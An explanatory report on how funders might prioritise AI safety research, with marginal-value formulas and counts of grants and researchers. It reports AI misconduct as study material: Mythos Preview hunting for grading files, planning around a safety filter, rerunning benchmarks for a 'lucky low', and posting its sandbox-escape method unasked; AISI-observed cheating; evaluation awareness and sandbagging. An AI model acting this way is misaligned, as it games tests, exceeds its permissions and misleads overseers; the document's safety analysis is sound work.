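# How to prioritise AI safety research: interpretability, emergent capabilities and unexpected behaviour

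## What is being prioritised, and who decides

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their developers never intended. The field has too little money and too few researchers to pursue every good idea, so funders and researchers have to prioritise some directions over others.

Suppose a funder has $10 million and three good proposals, each of which would need the full amount. One team wants to find the internal computations that lead a language model to give deceptive answers. Another wants to forecast which abilities the next generation of models will have before anyone trains them. The third wants to build alarms that go off when a model breaks the rules of a real task it is working on. All three teams are competent, so the funder can't choose on scientific quality alone. The funder first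 needs to know what kind of result each team is offering, and then what that result would do for safety.

### One model, three questions

The proposals fall into three areas: interpretability, emergent capabilities and unexpected behaviour. Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, is an unusually clear example of how they differ, though Anthropic has released newer models since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the company tested the model, which it then gave only to selected partners because the model was so good at attacking software.

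Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal states and computations. During one training episode, the model Mythos Preview searched the file system for files about how its task would be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. An internal pattern that Anthropic's researchers had already associated with strategic manipulation was active during the search. Such patterns need careful interpretation. In another episode, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then planned a workaround in which the user would add the setting by hand. Patterns for evasion and secrecy were active while it wrote the plan, yet the output of a different tool, which translates internal states into sentences, described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the patterns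 tracked getting round a check, but did not show that the model represented this as wrong.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability differently in its glossary, as the degree to which humans can understand a model's inner workings. The research sense is the useful one here, because a funder can only pay for research that might increase that understanding. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of this research that tries to identify the internal mechanisms that produce a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires that the researcher work with the model's internals and intervene on them to establish cause and effect.

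An emergent capability is an ability that is absent or unmeasurable in smaller models and appears in larger ones, often without anyone predicting it. The question here is what the successor to Mythos Preview will be able to do. Anthropic combined results from hundreds of benchmarks and about 300 models into one ability score, then plotted the scores of its own best models over time. The line became steeper at Mythos Preview. The recent slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the analysts split the line. The error bars were wide because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the trend would continue.

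A single score also doesn't show which abilities are growing. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) announced the model and called it "strikingly capable" at computer security. Yet *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks and that the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. How sudden the improvement looks depends on the test. Anthropic's previous best model had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it reliably. On a broader benchmark, which tests whether models can reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source software, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.83, which is progress but not a sudden jump.

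Bengio and colleagues include difficulty of prediction in their definition of emergent capabilities. This is a problem because an ability would stop being emergent as soon as somebody learned to forecast it, and a successful research programme would be left with nothing to study. The wording above leaves open whether prediction is possible.

Unexpected behaviour is anything a model does that its developers neither intended nor foresaw, however capable the model is. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of a sandbox, a computer with restricted connections, and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both. The escape is evidence about capability, because the tester asked for it. The unexpected behaviour was that the model also posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had requested.

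The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, studies a narrower kind of misconduct. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches a goal through an unintended shortcut. Every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat. When a configuration error made a task impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure. More capable models did not cheat more often, which is a good reason to treat conduct and capability separately. Cheating is a borderline case of unexpected behaviour. Developers don't want it, but they have known about it for more than a year, so only the particular forms it takes are still surprising.

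The areas overlap considerably. Sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test, belongs to all three: the hidden ability is a capability that forecasters missed, the concealment is behaviour that nobody intended, and examining the model's internals may be the way to discover both. Barez and colleagues note that some interpretability researchers study how models change during training in order to anticipate new capabilities. Anthropic used a model's internal patterns to flag suspicious training episodes, applying interpretability to detection. A workable rule is to file a project under the question it must answer to succeed: how the model produces its behaviour, what future models will be able to do, or whether a model is doing something unwanted. Without such a rule, the same grant is counted under two areas, and both look better funded than they are.

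### The technical vocabulary

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. If one of these numbers is large whenever the input contains the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, it carries information about that word.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations. Researchers run the model on labelled examples, record the activations, and fit a weighted sum that separates the labels. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that separated test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen test prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gets 0.5, so a probe at 0.7 does better than chance but still ranks three pairs in ten wrongly. A successful probe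 also does not prove that the model uses the information. Testing that requires altering the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes.

Whoever trains a probe must name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that requirement: it is a network that breaks activations into many features, of which few are active at once. Training pushes two quantities down together:

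$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

Here $h$ is the original activations, $\hat h$ is the SAE's reconstruction of them, and $z$ is the strengths of the features. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. People or other models then name a feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported over 30 million features from one mid-sized model, including one for genres of music that express discontent. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which suggests that the method had left most of them unmapped.

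Probes and SAEs are white-box methods, which use a model's internals. Black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. AISI's search for cheating was black-box, using a second language model to read records of what the tested models had written and done. Black-box methods are fast and cheap, and they can show that a model has an ability but, as Barez and colleagues point out, not that it lacks one.

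One of these outputs is the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. When Mythos Preview had to speed up a piece of software, it reran identical code about 160 times to get a favourable measurement, and its chain of thought included the line "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low." Monitors can't rely on the chain of thought to reveal cheating, because AISI found that models often cheated without any reasoning about it in the text.

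People who forecast capabilities use a different tool, the scaling law, which is a fitted curve that relates a model's performance to its size, data or computing power. If the error rate falls by a tenth with every tenfold increase in computing power (an invented figure), forecasters can use the curve to estimate the error rate after the next tenfold increase before anyone pays for it.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. Anthropic estimated from Mythos Preview's internals that the model considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural test suite. In June 2026 Anthropic reported significant rates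 of evaluation awareness in a later model, Mythos 5, which also did not always say when it recognised a test. This affects anyone who pays for testing. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to issue a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

### Who can move what

Research in all three areas needs money, staff, computing power and access to models, all of which AI companies control. Anthropic could train an SAE on Mythos Preview because it owned the model, while most outsiders could not even prompt it. Companies also decide how much outsiders see. Even AISI, which is better placed than most outsiders, had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of cheating in the chain of thought because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

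Philanthropic funders support research through grants. An early example is the grants programme of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which drew on donations from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Grants can fairly easily cover salaries and computing time, but they secure hardly any access to unreleased models. A funder with 10 million dollars can't buy the activations of such a model if the developer refuses. It can pay for work on open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that training produced. Ready-made SAEs are already public for some of these models, such as Google's Gemma 2.

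Governments have money too, and more leverage over access to models. AISI says it has substantial funding and computing resources, priority access to top models, and technical staff that include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments can also write rules. Amodei wanted them to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model, but he thought it was too early to mandate interpretability inspections because it was unclear what a law should require.

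Universities allocate the time of academics and students, and they decide what the next cohort learns. Amodei thinks interpretability suits them well because many parts of it don't need huge computing resources. Individual researchers control the least, a few years of their own work, but they can redirect it without a committee's approval.

### Why the next unit matters

Each of these decision-makers allocates only part of the field's resources, adding to or taking from what others are already doing. They therefore need to know the marginal value of each area, meaning how much the next unit of money or work would reduce risk, rather than the area's overall importance. *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, a Future of Life Institute interview from about 2017 with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, already describes a mathematical model by his colleague Max Dalton of how extra funding and people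 turn into progress on a safety problem.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two questions can have different answers. Suppose solving interpretability would remove 10 units of risk and solving capability forecasting would remove 4. A hundred teams already work on interpretability and five on forecasting. If one more team would remove 0.02 units in interpretability and 0.1 in forecasting, it should work on forecasting, even though solving interpretability would remove more risk in total. However, the next grant in a busy area sometimes achieves more than the last one did, for example because later teams can use public sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of training their own.

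The right priority also depends on who is deciding, so two decision-makers can agree on every fact about the three areas and still be right to choose differently. A company can give outside researchers access to its newest model, which no grant can replace, while a philanthropist may do more good in an area where research isn't held back by lack of access to models.

Other safety work, including better training methods, security and policy research, competes for the same resources. AISI notes that training models not to cheat would be a more fundamental fix than detecting cheating, though perhaps not an easy one. This report covers only interpretability, emergent capabilities and unexpected behaviour, so a funder who identifies the best of the three still has to ask whether other safety work would make better use of the 10 million dollars.

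## Say how a result would reduce risk, and estimate by how much

A theory of impact is the chain of steps by which a research result should reduce harm. All three teams that want the $10 million need one, because a result prevents harm only if someone acts differently because of it. It helps to write out the chain before estimating anything, because the project fails if any step fails, and the step most likely to fail is often outside the researchers' control.

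### From a result to a harm avoided

An interpretability result has to pass through these steps:

1. Researchers take a reading from a model's internals, for example that the model gave a false answer in order to mislead its user.
2. The reading is true. This is the weakest step.
3. The reading adds something that cheaper methods missed.
4. The developer acts on it by retraining the model, restricting it or delaying its release.
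5. The model does not go on to cause the harm.

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gives a good example of how an interpretability result could reduce risk. Suppose a model inserts a security flaw into important monitoring code. The company should raise the alarm and fix the problem comprehensively if the model was scheming, but milder fixes will do if it was confused. The flaw looks the same either way, so the company could examine the model's internals to tell which it was, and might find strong enough evidence to justify the comprehensive response.

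The team thinks interpretability is weak at giving complete or precise explanations, so it looks for evidence about single incidents instead of trying to prove that a model is safe. This makes step 2 easier, but it is still difficult. For example, Anthropic could not tell from the internals of Claude Mythos Preview whether the model represented its workaround for a safety filter as wrong, which is very close to asking whether a model is scheming or confused.

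*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 essay, disputes steps 2 and 3. If researchers find a feature that responds to guns, they don't know whether the system is dangerous or just good at recognising guns. A deceptive model's computation also need not involve deception when researchers examine it. According to the essay, if a company announced that it had caught a model deceiving people, it would probably have done so mostly through ordinary prompting. One part of the essay is now out of date, because Anthropic uses internal patterns to flag suspicious training episodes, the kind of practical use the essay found lacking. The objection that simpler methods such as prompting could catch deception is harder to dismiss.

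Capability prediction has a different chain:

1. Forecasters predict that a future model will have a particular ability by a particular date.
2. The prediction is accurate enough to act on.
3. It comes early enough to leave time for preparations.
4. A company or government changes its preparations because of it. This is the weakest step.
5. The new preparations prevent or limit the harm.

How much warning a forecast needs to give depends on what people have to prepare. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes forecasts for small language models made about 15% of the training run before an ability emerged. In a hypothetical 100-day run, that would be 15 days' notice, which is enough to schedule extra tests but not to repair the software that a new hacking ability would threaten. The method also needs a known internal precursor of the ability, and nobody has established that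 it works on leading models.

Even so, step 4 looks weaker than steps 2 and 3. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that predictions and scenarios about advanced AI already exist, but governments underuse them because nobody has turned them into statements of what a government must be able to do. More forecasts may be coming, as Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports a proposal that AI providers estimate when their future systems will exceed the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. These estimates would not by themselves give anyone a way to respond. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), which is about early warnings of tipping events, says more generally that a warning's usefulness depends on what decisions its recipient can make as well as on the forecaster's skill.

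*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that policies on dangerous capabilities assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is much worse than building evaluation infrastructure too early. That seems right, but if a government should prepare whatever the forecast, a better forecast won't change what it should do. Forecasting is most useful for preparations that are too expensive to make on suspicion alone.

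For the detection of unexpected behaviour, the steps are:

1. A monitor or test picks up something that a model did and nobody intended.
2. Reviewers confirm that it is a real fault and not a false alarm.
3. They do so before the fault causes serious harm.
4. The developer repairs the fault, and the repair lasts. This is the weakest step.
5. The model and its successors do not cause the harm.

Finding odd behaviour is fairly easy. The Google DeepMind team had language models read training transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro, and the models found evaluation awareness and unusual displays of emotion, among other things. Examples of lasting repairs are much harder to find, and cheating persisted in AISI's tests. A monitor can reduce harm without a repair by blocking each bad action as it happens, but it has to keep working for as long as the fault remains.

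Interpretability can also contribute to the detection chain. Google DeepMind's team expects that investigating flagged behaviour closely would reduce false alarms at step 2. It also expects that probes used as monitors for step 1 would need little extra compute, because they mostly reuse computation the model already does. A funder should judge such a project by the whole chain, including its weak fourth step.

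### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A chain shows where a project could fail, but not how much risk reduction a grant would buy. The usual tool for that is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 for the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into a quantitative formula in late 2014. With risk as the thing to reduce, the formula is a product of three ratios:

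$$\frac{\text{risk reduced}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}}\times\frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ increase in resources}}\times\frac{\%\text{ increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The ratios are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. This leaves risk reduced per extra dollar, which is marginal value.

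Here is an example with invented numbers. An area receives $20 million, so another $1 million increases its funding by 5%. If each 1% increase solves 0.2% of the problem, the extra $1 million solves 1% of it. If solving the whole problem would remove 10 units of risk, the extra $1 million removes 0.1 units.

### Logarithmic returns

Neglectedness is easy to calculate once somebody has counted the money, because an extra dollar is a larger percentage of a small budget than of a large one. To go further, a funder needs an assumption about how progress depends on resources. The common one is that the same percentage increase always buys the same progress, so that going from $5 million to $10 million achieves as much as going from $50 million to $100 million. Total risk reduction $V$ is then a logarithm of the resources $x$ already in the area:

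$$V(x)=w\ln x+\text{constant}$$

The value of the next dollar is the slope of this curve:

$$\frac{dV}{dx}=\frac{w}{x}$$

Here $w$ is the area's weight (importance multiplied by tractability) and $1/x$ is its neglectedness. Each doubling of resources does about $0.69w$ of good. If interpretability had four times the weight of capability forecasting and ten times the money (both figures are invented), the next dollar would do 0.4 times as much good in interpretability as in forecasting.

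Cotton-Barratt gives a theoretical and an empirical reason to expect returns like this. Suppose a field contains ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally useful (the numbers are invented). If researchers start with the easiest, the first $10 million solves ten problems, the next $100 million solves ten more, and the next $1 billion another ten. Cotton-Barratt shows that roughly the same pattern holds when researchers choose problems by their ratio of benefit to cost, or work on all of them in parallel. The argument holds only if difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude and isn't strongly correlated with benefit. It also fails if one discovery matters far more than all the others.

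The evidence for logarithmic returns comes from fields whose resources grew exponentially, where such returns predict steady output. In *Part 4: The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States grew roughly linearly while the resources behind them grew exponentially. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reported the same pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries. This evidence is only suggestive. As Cotton-Barratt says, it is unclear whether the drug figures are entirely due to researchers having solved the easier problems first.

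Some people do think that one discovery in interpretability would matter more than everything else in the field. For a single problem of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived a similar rule:

$$\text{marginal value}=\frac{B}{z}\times\frac{p}{\ln(y/z)}$$

$B$ is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, $z$ is total spending so far, and $p$ is the chance that somebody solves the problem before total spending reaches $y$. The expression is $w/x$ again, with a formula for the weight. The logarithm reduces the effect of a wrong guess about difficulty. A funder who thinks a problem will take 10,000 times the spending so far, instead of 100 times, only has to halve the estimate, because the logarithm rises from 4.6 to 9.2.

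*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* extends this reasoning. If doubling the resources for a baseline problem solves an expected 10% of it, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to make the same progress. Most solvable problems are easier than that. Importance and neglectedness can vary much more, so they usually determine the ranking. The essay makes an exception for problems that nobody has a plan for solving. This exception is a crux for interpretability, because a critic who thinks nobody knows how to detect deception from a model's internals can reject the 100-fold limit.

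The formula uses total spending, but totals are hard to find, and Cotton-Barratt's quick version uses annual spending instead. This is a reasonable substitute when areas grow at similar rates, but areas with the same annual spending can have very different totals if their growth rates differ. Suppose two areas each receive $20 million this year, and spending has always grown at 50% a year in one and 10% in the other (invented figures again). The first has received about $60 million in total and the second about $220 million.

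### Where the rule goes wrong

Some problems have a threshold below which money achieves almost nothing. A comment under *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives the example of the COVID-19 vaccine. When the virus appeared, nobody had worked on a vaccine for it, so under the rule, the first few dollars would have been enormously valuable. But increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have produced and distributed doses for billions of people, whereas increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a large difference.

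A threshold is a problem for the rule only if the funder has some idea where it is. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* models a problem that is solved only when spending reaches a critical amount, and Cotton-Barratt gets roughly logarithmic returns by averaging over the possible amounts. This is why the comment calls logarithmic returns an "ignorance prior", an assumption to use until one knows better. In crisis preparedness, somebody may already know better. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* warns that a government with only some of the capabilities it needs may in effect have none. If so, a grant that improves only its forecasts could be worth very little.

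The rule can also mislead in young fields. As $x$ approaches zero, $w/x$ approaches infinity, so almost any untouched topic can look like the best use of money. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius describes being drawn to barely studied animal welfare problems for this reason, and later seeing that their neglect was also a disadvantage. The first people in a field have to pay set-up costs and have no predecessors to learn from. Early spending may have increasing returns because it makes later work cheaper, as public SAEs do in interpretability.

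80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* replies that diminishing returns are normal for whole problem areas, and that increasing returns are more likely inside organisations. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of all contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. Quadrupling resources halves the value of the next dollar under a square root, and cuts it to a quarter under a logarithm. Returns in a new field could therefore still diminish, but more slowly than $w/x$ implies. All three areas have already had some work, so the square root is a more plausible correction for them than increasing returns.

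The most important objection here is probably that people define areas too loosely to count anything. *ITN 201* (2025) describes a trick for making any cause look better. Someone widens the cause to include neighbouring problems that are 1,000 times as important, nearly untouched and almost impossible to solve, then applies the rule of thumb that tractability varies by at most a factor of 100. The cause now looks ten times as good, although the next dollar would pay for the same work. An interpretability advocate could accidentally do this by describing the goal as "make sure that advanced AI never deceives anyone".

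The same essay warns against defining a problem broadly when judging its importance and narrowly when counting spending on it. If the importance of interpretability includes all the benefits of trustworthy AI, the spending has to include all the other work that makes AI trustworthy, not only the salaries of people who study activations. Narrow definitions can also mislead. 80,000 Hours notes that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to rank above a broad one, as malaria ranks above global health. The best remedy is to start with the work the grant would fund, count the money going to that kind of work, and credit the work only with the risk it could remove.

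### A fuller estimate

The framework ranks areas, but the funder has to choose a project. It is easier to connect an estimate to the theory of impact if each input corresponds to something that could go wrong:

$$\text{risk reduction}=h\times s\times a\times u\times c$$

Here $h$ is the chance of the harm, and $s$ is the share of it that a working method would prevent. The grant raises the chance that the method works in time by $a$. $u$ is the chance that developers or governments use the method, and $c$ is the share of the benefit that would not have happened anyway. Estimating $c$ requires a view of what other funders and companies would have done. The formula leaves out side effects that increase risk.

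Suppose $10 million could pay for either an interpretability project or a monitoring project. Every number in this table is invented. The last column gives the value at which the interpretability project would match the monitoring project if nothing else changed.

| Input | Interpretability | Monitoring | Interpretability draws level at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm | 5% | 5% | never, if both address the same harm |
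| Share a working method prevents | 20% | 10% | 26.7% |
| Added chance it works in time | 2% | 5% | 2.7% |
| Chance that somebody uses it | 50% | 80% | 66.7% |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Risk reduction (percentage points) | 0.006 | 0.008 | |

The monitoring project ranks higher, although it prevents half as much harm when it works and other people are more likely to do it anyway. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has made a similar trade-off within one research area. The summary of his July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin describes a change from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal".

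Because the formula is a product, changing any one input by a given percentage changes the result by the same percentage. Interpretability would match the monitoring project if any one of its inputs rose by a third. The ranking is therefore most sensitive to the input most likely to be wrong by a third or more, which is the added chance that the method works in time. Hardly anyone can tell a 2% chance from a 2.7% chance. If the chance for interpretability could be anywhere from 0.5% to 8%, its result would be between 0.0015 and 0.024 percentage points, which ranges from far below the monitoring project's result to three times as high. The funder can narrow down some of the other inputs by asking people, for example by asking developers whether they would use the method.

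An error in the estimated chance of a harm does not affect the ranking of two projects that address that harm, because it changes both results by the same factor. In *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a student estimated the value of a research career by multiplying similar quantities. The student attributed a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe to a group of forecasters whose estimate was actually 25%. An error of that size, a factor of 33, matters a great deal to somebody choosing between AI safety and global health, but not to somebody choosing between two projects that address the same catastrophe. The student was least confident about how much safety research reduces risk, and took that figure from a range suggested by a forum commenter.

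Cotton-Barratt's single-problem model at least gives the added chance some structure. Suppose that $100 million will have gone into interpretability by the time the method is needed. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that success requires a total somewhere between $100 million and $1 billion, with equal probability for each proportional step. Another $10 million then adds

$$0.5\times\frac{\ln(110/100)}{\ln(1000/100)}\approx 2\%$$

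If monitoring will have received $40 million, and there is a 50% chance that success requires between $40 million and $400 million, the same calculation gives about 5%. These figures are invented and match those in the table, and the whole difference between 2% and 5% comes from neglectedness. The result still depends heavily on opinion. If a funder raises the 50% for interpretability to 70%, the added chance becomes 2.9%, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

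The formula also simplifies timing by treating a method as either ready in time or too late. In the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), safety knowledge reduces all later hazards, so earlier knowledge protects against more of the danger. If the monitoring project would deliver something useful next year and the interpretability project only in five years, the table understates the advantage of monitoring. But an interpretability method that kept working on later models might protect people for longer.

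The inputs to a product like this may also all be wrong in the same direction, as *ITN 201* warns. A team that is 20% too optimistic about each of the four inputs specific to its project will report about twice the true figure, a larger error than the gap between the two projects. A funder should therefore treat 0.006 and 0.008 as a tie, and look for better evidence on the added chance of success. The easiest part of that evidence to improve is the estimate of how much money and work already goes into each area.

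## Count the money and researchers already in each area

The value of the next dollar in an area depends on how much money and work the area already has, which is the $x$ in the logarithmic rule. Nobody publishes $x$ for interpretability, emergent capabilities or unexpected behaviour, so a funder has to estimate it from grant announcements, surveys and project lists. A funder who finds only half the money in an area will think the next dollar there does twice as much good as it does.

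To avoid the worst mistakes, the count should cover a single year, with any five-year budget spread over its five years. It should record each dollar once, under the organisation that finally spends it, and separate money paid from money promised. Each project belongs under the question it has to answer, and projects that fit none of the three areas go in a separate category. That category is very large for the grants of 2025 and 2026.

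### Grants in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. Judging by its public grants, about $400 million of that went to AI safety, counting policy work and training programmes as well as technical research.

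Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals, worth about $40 million, is easier to sort because *TAIS RFP* describes the 21 research areas it covered. Ten are mainly about unexpected behaviour, including control evaluations, which test whether a set of safeguards would catch a model that was trying to sabotage its developers. Five are about interpretability, and six, such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge, belong to neither. None is mainly about forecasting capabilities. Some placements are debatable. Activation monitoring, for example, uses a model's internals, but it counts here as unexpected behaviour because its purpose is to catch bad behaviour.

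Open Philanthropy also marked seven topics as favourites. Five are about unexpected behaviour and only one, practical applications of white-box techniques, is about interpretability. This is decent evidence of what the funder wanted, but only weak evidence of how it spent the $40 million, since a single topic could have taken a large part of the money.

The biggest grant of 2026, $160 million from Coefficient Giving to Resolution, mostly falls outside the three areas. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes plans for alignment theory and rigorous experiments, with AI systems doing part of the reasoning. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Berger calling the grant Coefficient's biggest for technical safety so far. A careful count would list the $108 million base grant separately from the other $52 million, which depends on how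 well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The base grant includes a small budget for grants to other groups, and that money should be counted only under the groups that spend it.

A grant to Redwood Research is much easier to assign to one area. Redwood works on AI control, which means getting useful work from models that might be misaligned while catching any attempt at sabotage. When a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach, which is work on unexpected behaviour. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, as Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. This one grant is nearly as large as the whole 2025 request for proposals.

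The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, allocated about $34 million to 89 organisations in 2025, including about $29 million for AI. Many of these organisations do several kinds of work, so a funder would need their internal budgets to divide the money among the three areas. AISI's Alignment Project has £27 million for about 60 projects on alignment in general, and somebody would have to read them one by one to sort them by area. The £27 million includes both government and private money. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a $7.5 million contribution, roughly a fifth of the total.

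Some support comes as credits instead of money. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 per project in credits for Tinker, its service for training open-weight models. The suggested topics include reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task, and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Despite its name, emergent misalignment belongs under unexpected behaviour, not emergent capabilities, because it concerns how a model behaves. The company also invites work on forecasting risk, which few of the funders here mention.

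On this evidence, philanthropists are more interested in unexpected behaviour than in interpretability, and they put very little into capability forecasting. But grants are a poor guide to total resources, because companies and universities employ many of the researchers.

### Researchers

Counting people partly solves this problem, because company researchers who publish can be counted even when their company's budget isn't public. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey by the consultancy Arb Research, sorts the field's papers and posts under dozens of headings. For most headings, it also estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), counting two people working half-time as one FTE. This table adds up the estimates for the headings that clearly belong to one of the three areas.

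| Area | Headings included | FTEs | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Reverse engineering, sparse coding (including SAEs) and nine others | 314–734 | 166 |
| Unexpected behaviour | Chain-of-thought monitoring, control, emergent misalignment, lie detectors, concept monitoring | 85–350 | 78 |
| Emergent capabilities | Learning dynamics, measures of general ability | 20–100 | 19 |

Interpretability probably has the most people, but the ranges are too wide to say by how much. It could have slightly fewer than unexpected behaviour or nearly nine times as many. The midpoints give a ratio of 2.4. If that ratio were right and the two areas were equally important and tractable, another researcher would do 2.4 times as much good in unexpected behaviour.

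The true ratio may well be lower, because the interpretability total probably counts some people twice. Two of the interpretability headings, "pragmatic" and "other", have the same estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs and the same leading names. Neel Nanda is on both lists, and also on the lists for lie detectors and for comparing models before and after fine-tuning.

The totals for the other two areas are also too low. The table leaves out most people who build behavioural tests, such as those behind the review's 11 papers on whether models understand themselves and their situation. It also leaves out 34 papers on testing for particular capabilities and 13 on testing autonomy. Forecasters need these tests to measure what a model can do now, but the tests don't predict what the next model will do.

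Arb Research acknowledges that its estimates are rough. Its reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, were not specialists in most of the topics, and used only public information. They also estimated that over 500 FTEs work on "iterative alignment", the routine work of training models to give better outputs, which falls outside all three areas.

Counting by organisation misses small groups, whereas counting by topic tends to include people who work on several topics more than once. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) adds up staff across the organisations its author could find. A commenter replied that dozens were missing, and the author agreed to add some that the search had missed. A funder with time to do both counts can at least see how much the totals differ.

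Fellowships give some idea of where new researchers will go. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labelled each with research themes, treating it as a senior researcher's bet on what is worth learning. This measures something slightly different from current staffing. A mentor stream may take several fellows while a project takes one, and a theme may be popular partly because it is easy to teach, as interpretability is when students can work on open-weight models with public SAEs.

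A project can also belong to more than one theme. SPAR (2026) lists 137 projects for its spring round, including one at Berkeley that aims to detect signs of deception inside a model and stop the model before it acts. SPAR labels it as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. An analyst who counts every label will count this project three times, and the shares will add up to more than 100%. Under the filing rule, it counts once, as unexpected behaviour.

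### Money and attention out of step

The gap between grants and staffing looks enormous in *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026. It draws on 323 dated events, including 79 grants worth $763.6 million, and on yearly counts of preprints. For each direction, the analysis works out how many preprints the grants would have produced at the field's average rate per dollar, then compares this with the actual number:

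$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{actual preprints}}{\text{average preprints per dollar}\times\text{grant money}}$$

For interpretability, the gap is about 37. Its preprints rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, while its itemised grants totalled only $1.04 million over the whole period. Governance has the opposite imbalance, with more money than expected for its publications. Evaluations had no itemised grants before 2024 but have since received about $96.7 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025, which puts them close to the field average.

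If a funder put these totals into the logarithmic rule and weighted the two directions equally, the next dollar would look 93 times as valuable in interpretability as in evaluations. That ratio isn't credible. At an invented cost of $200,000 per person per year, the low estimate of 314 interpretability researchers implies spending of about $63 million a year, 60 times the $1.04 million of interpretability grants that the history lists for the whole period. Companies and universities must cover much of the cost, and some of the rest is probably in the $326 million that the history classes as field-building. The history also lists venture capital separately from grants, including $50 million for Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

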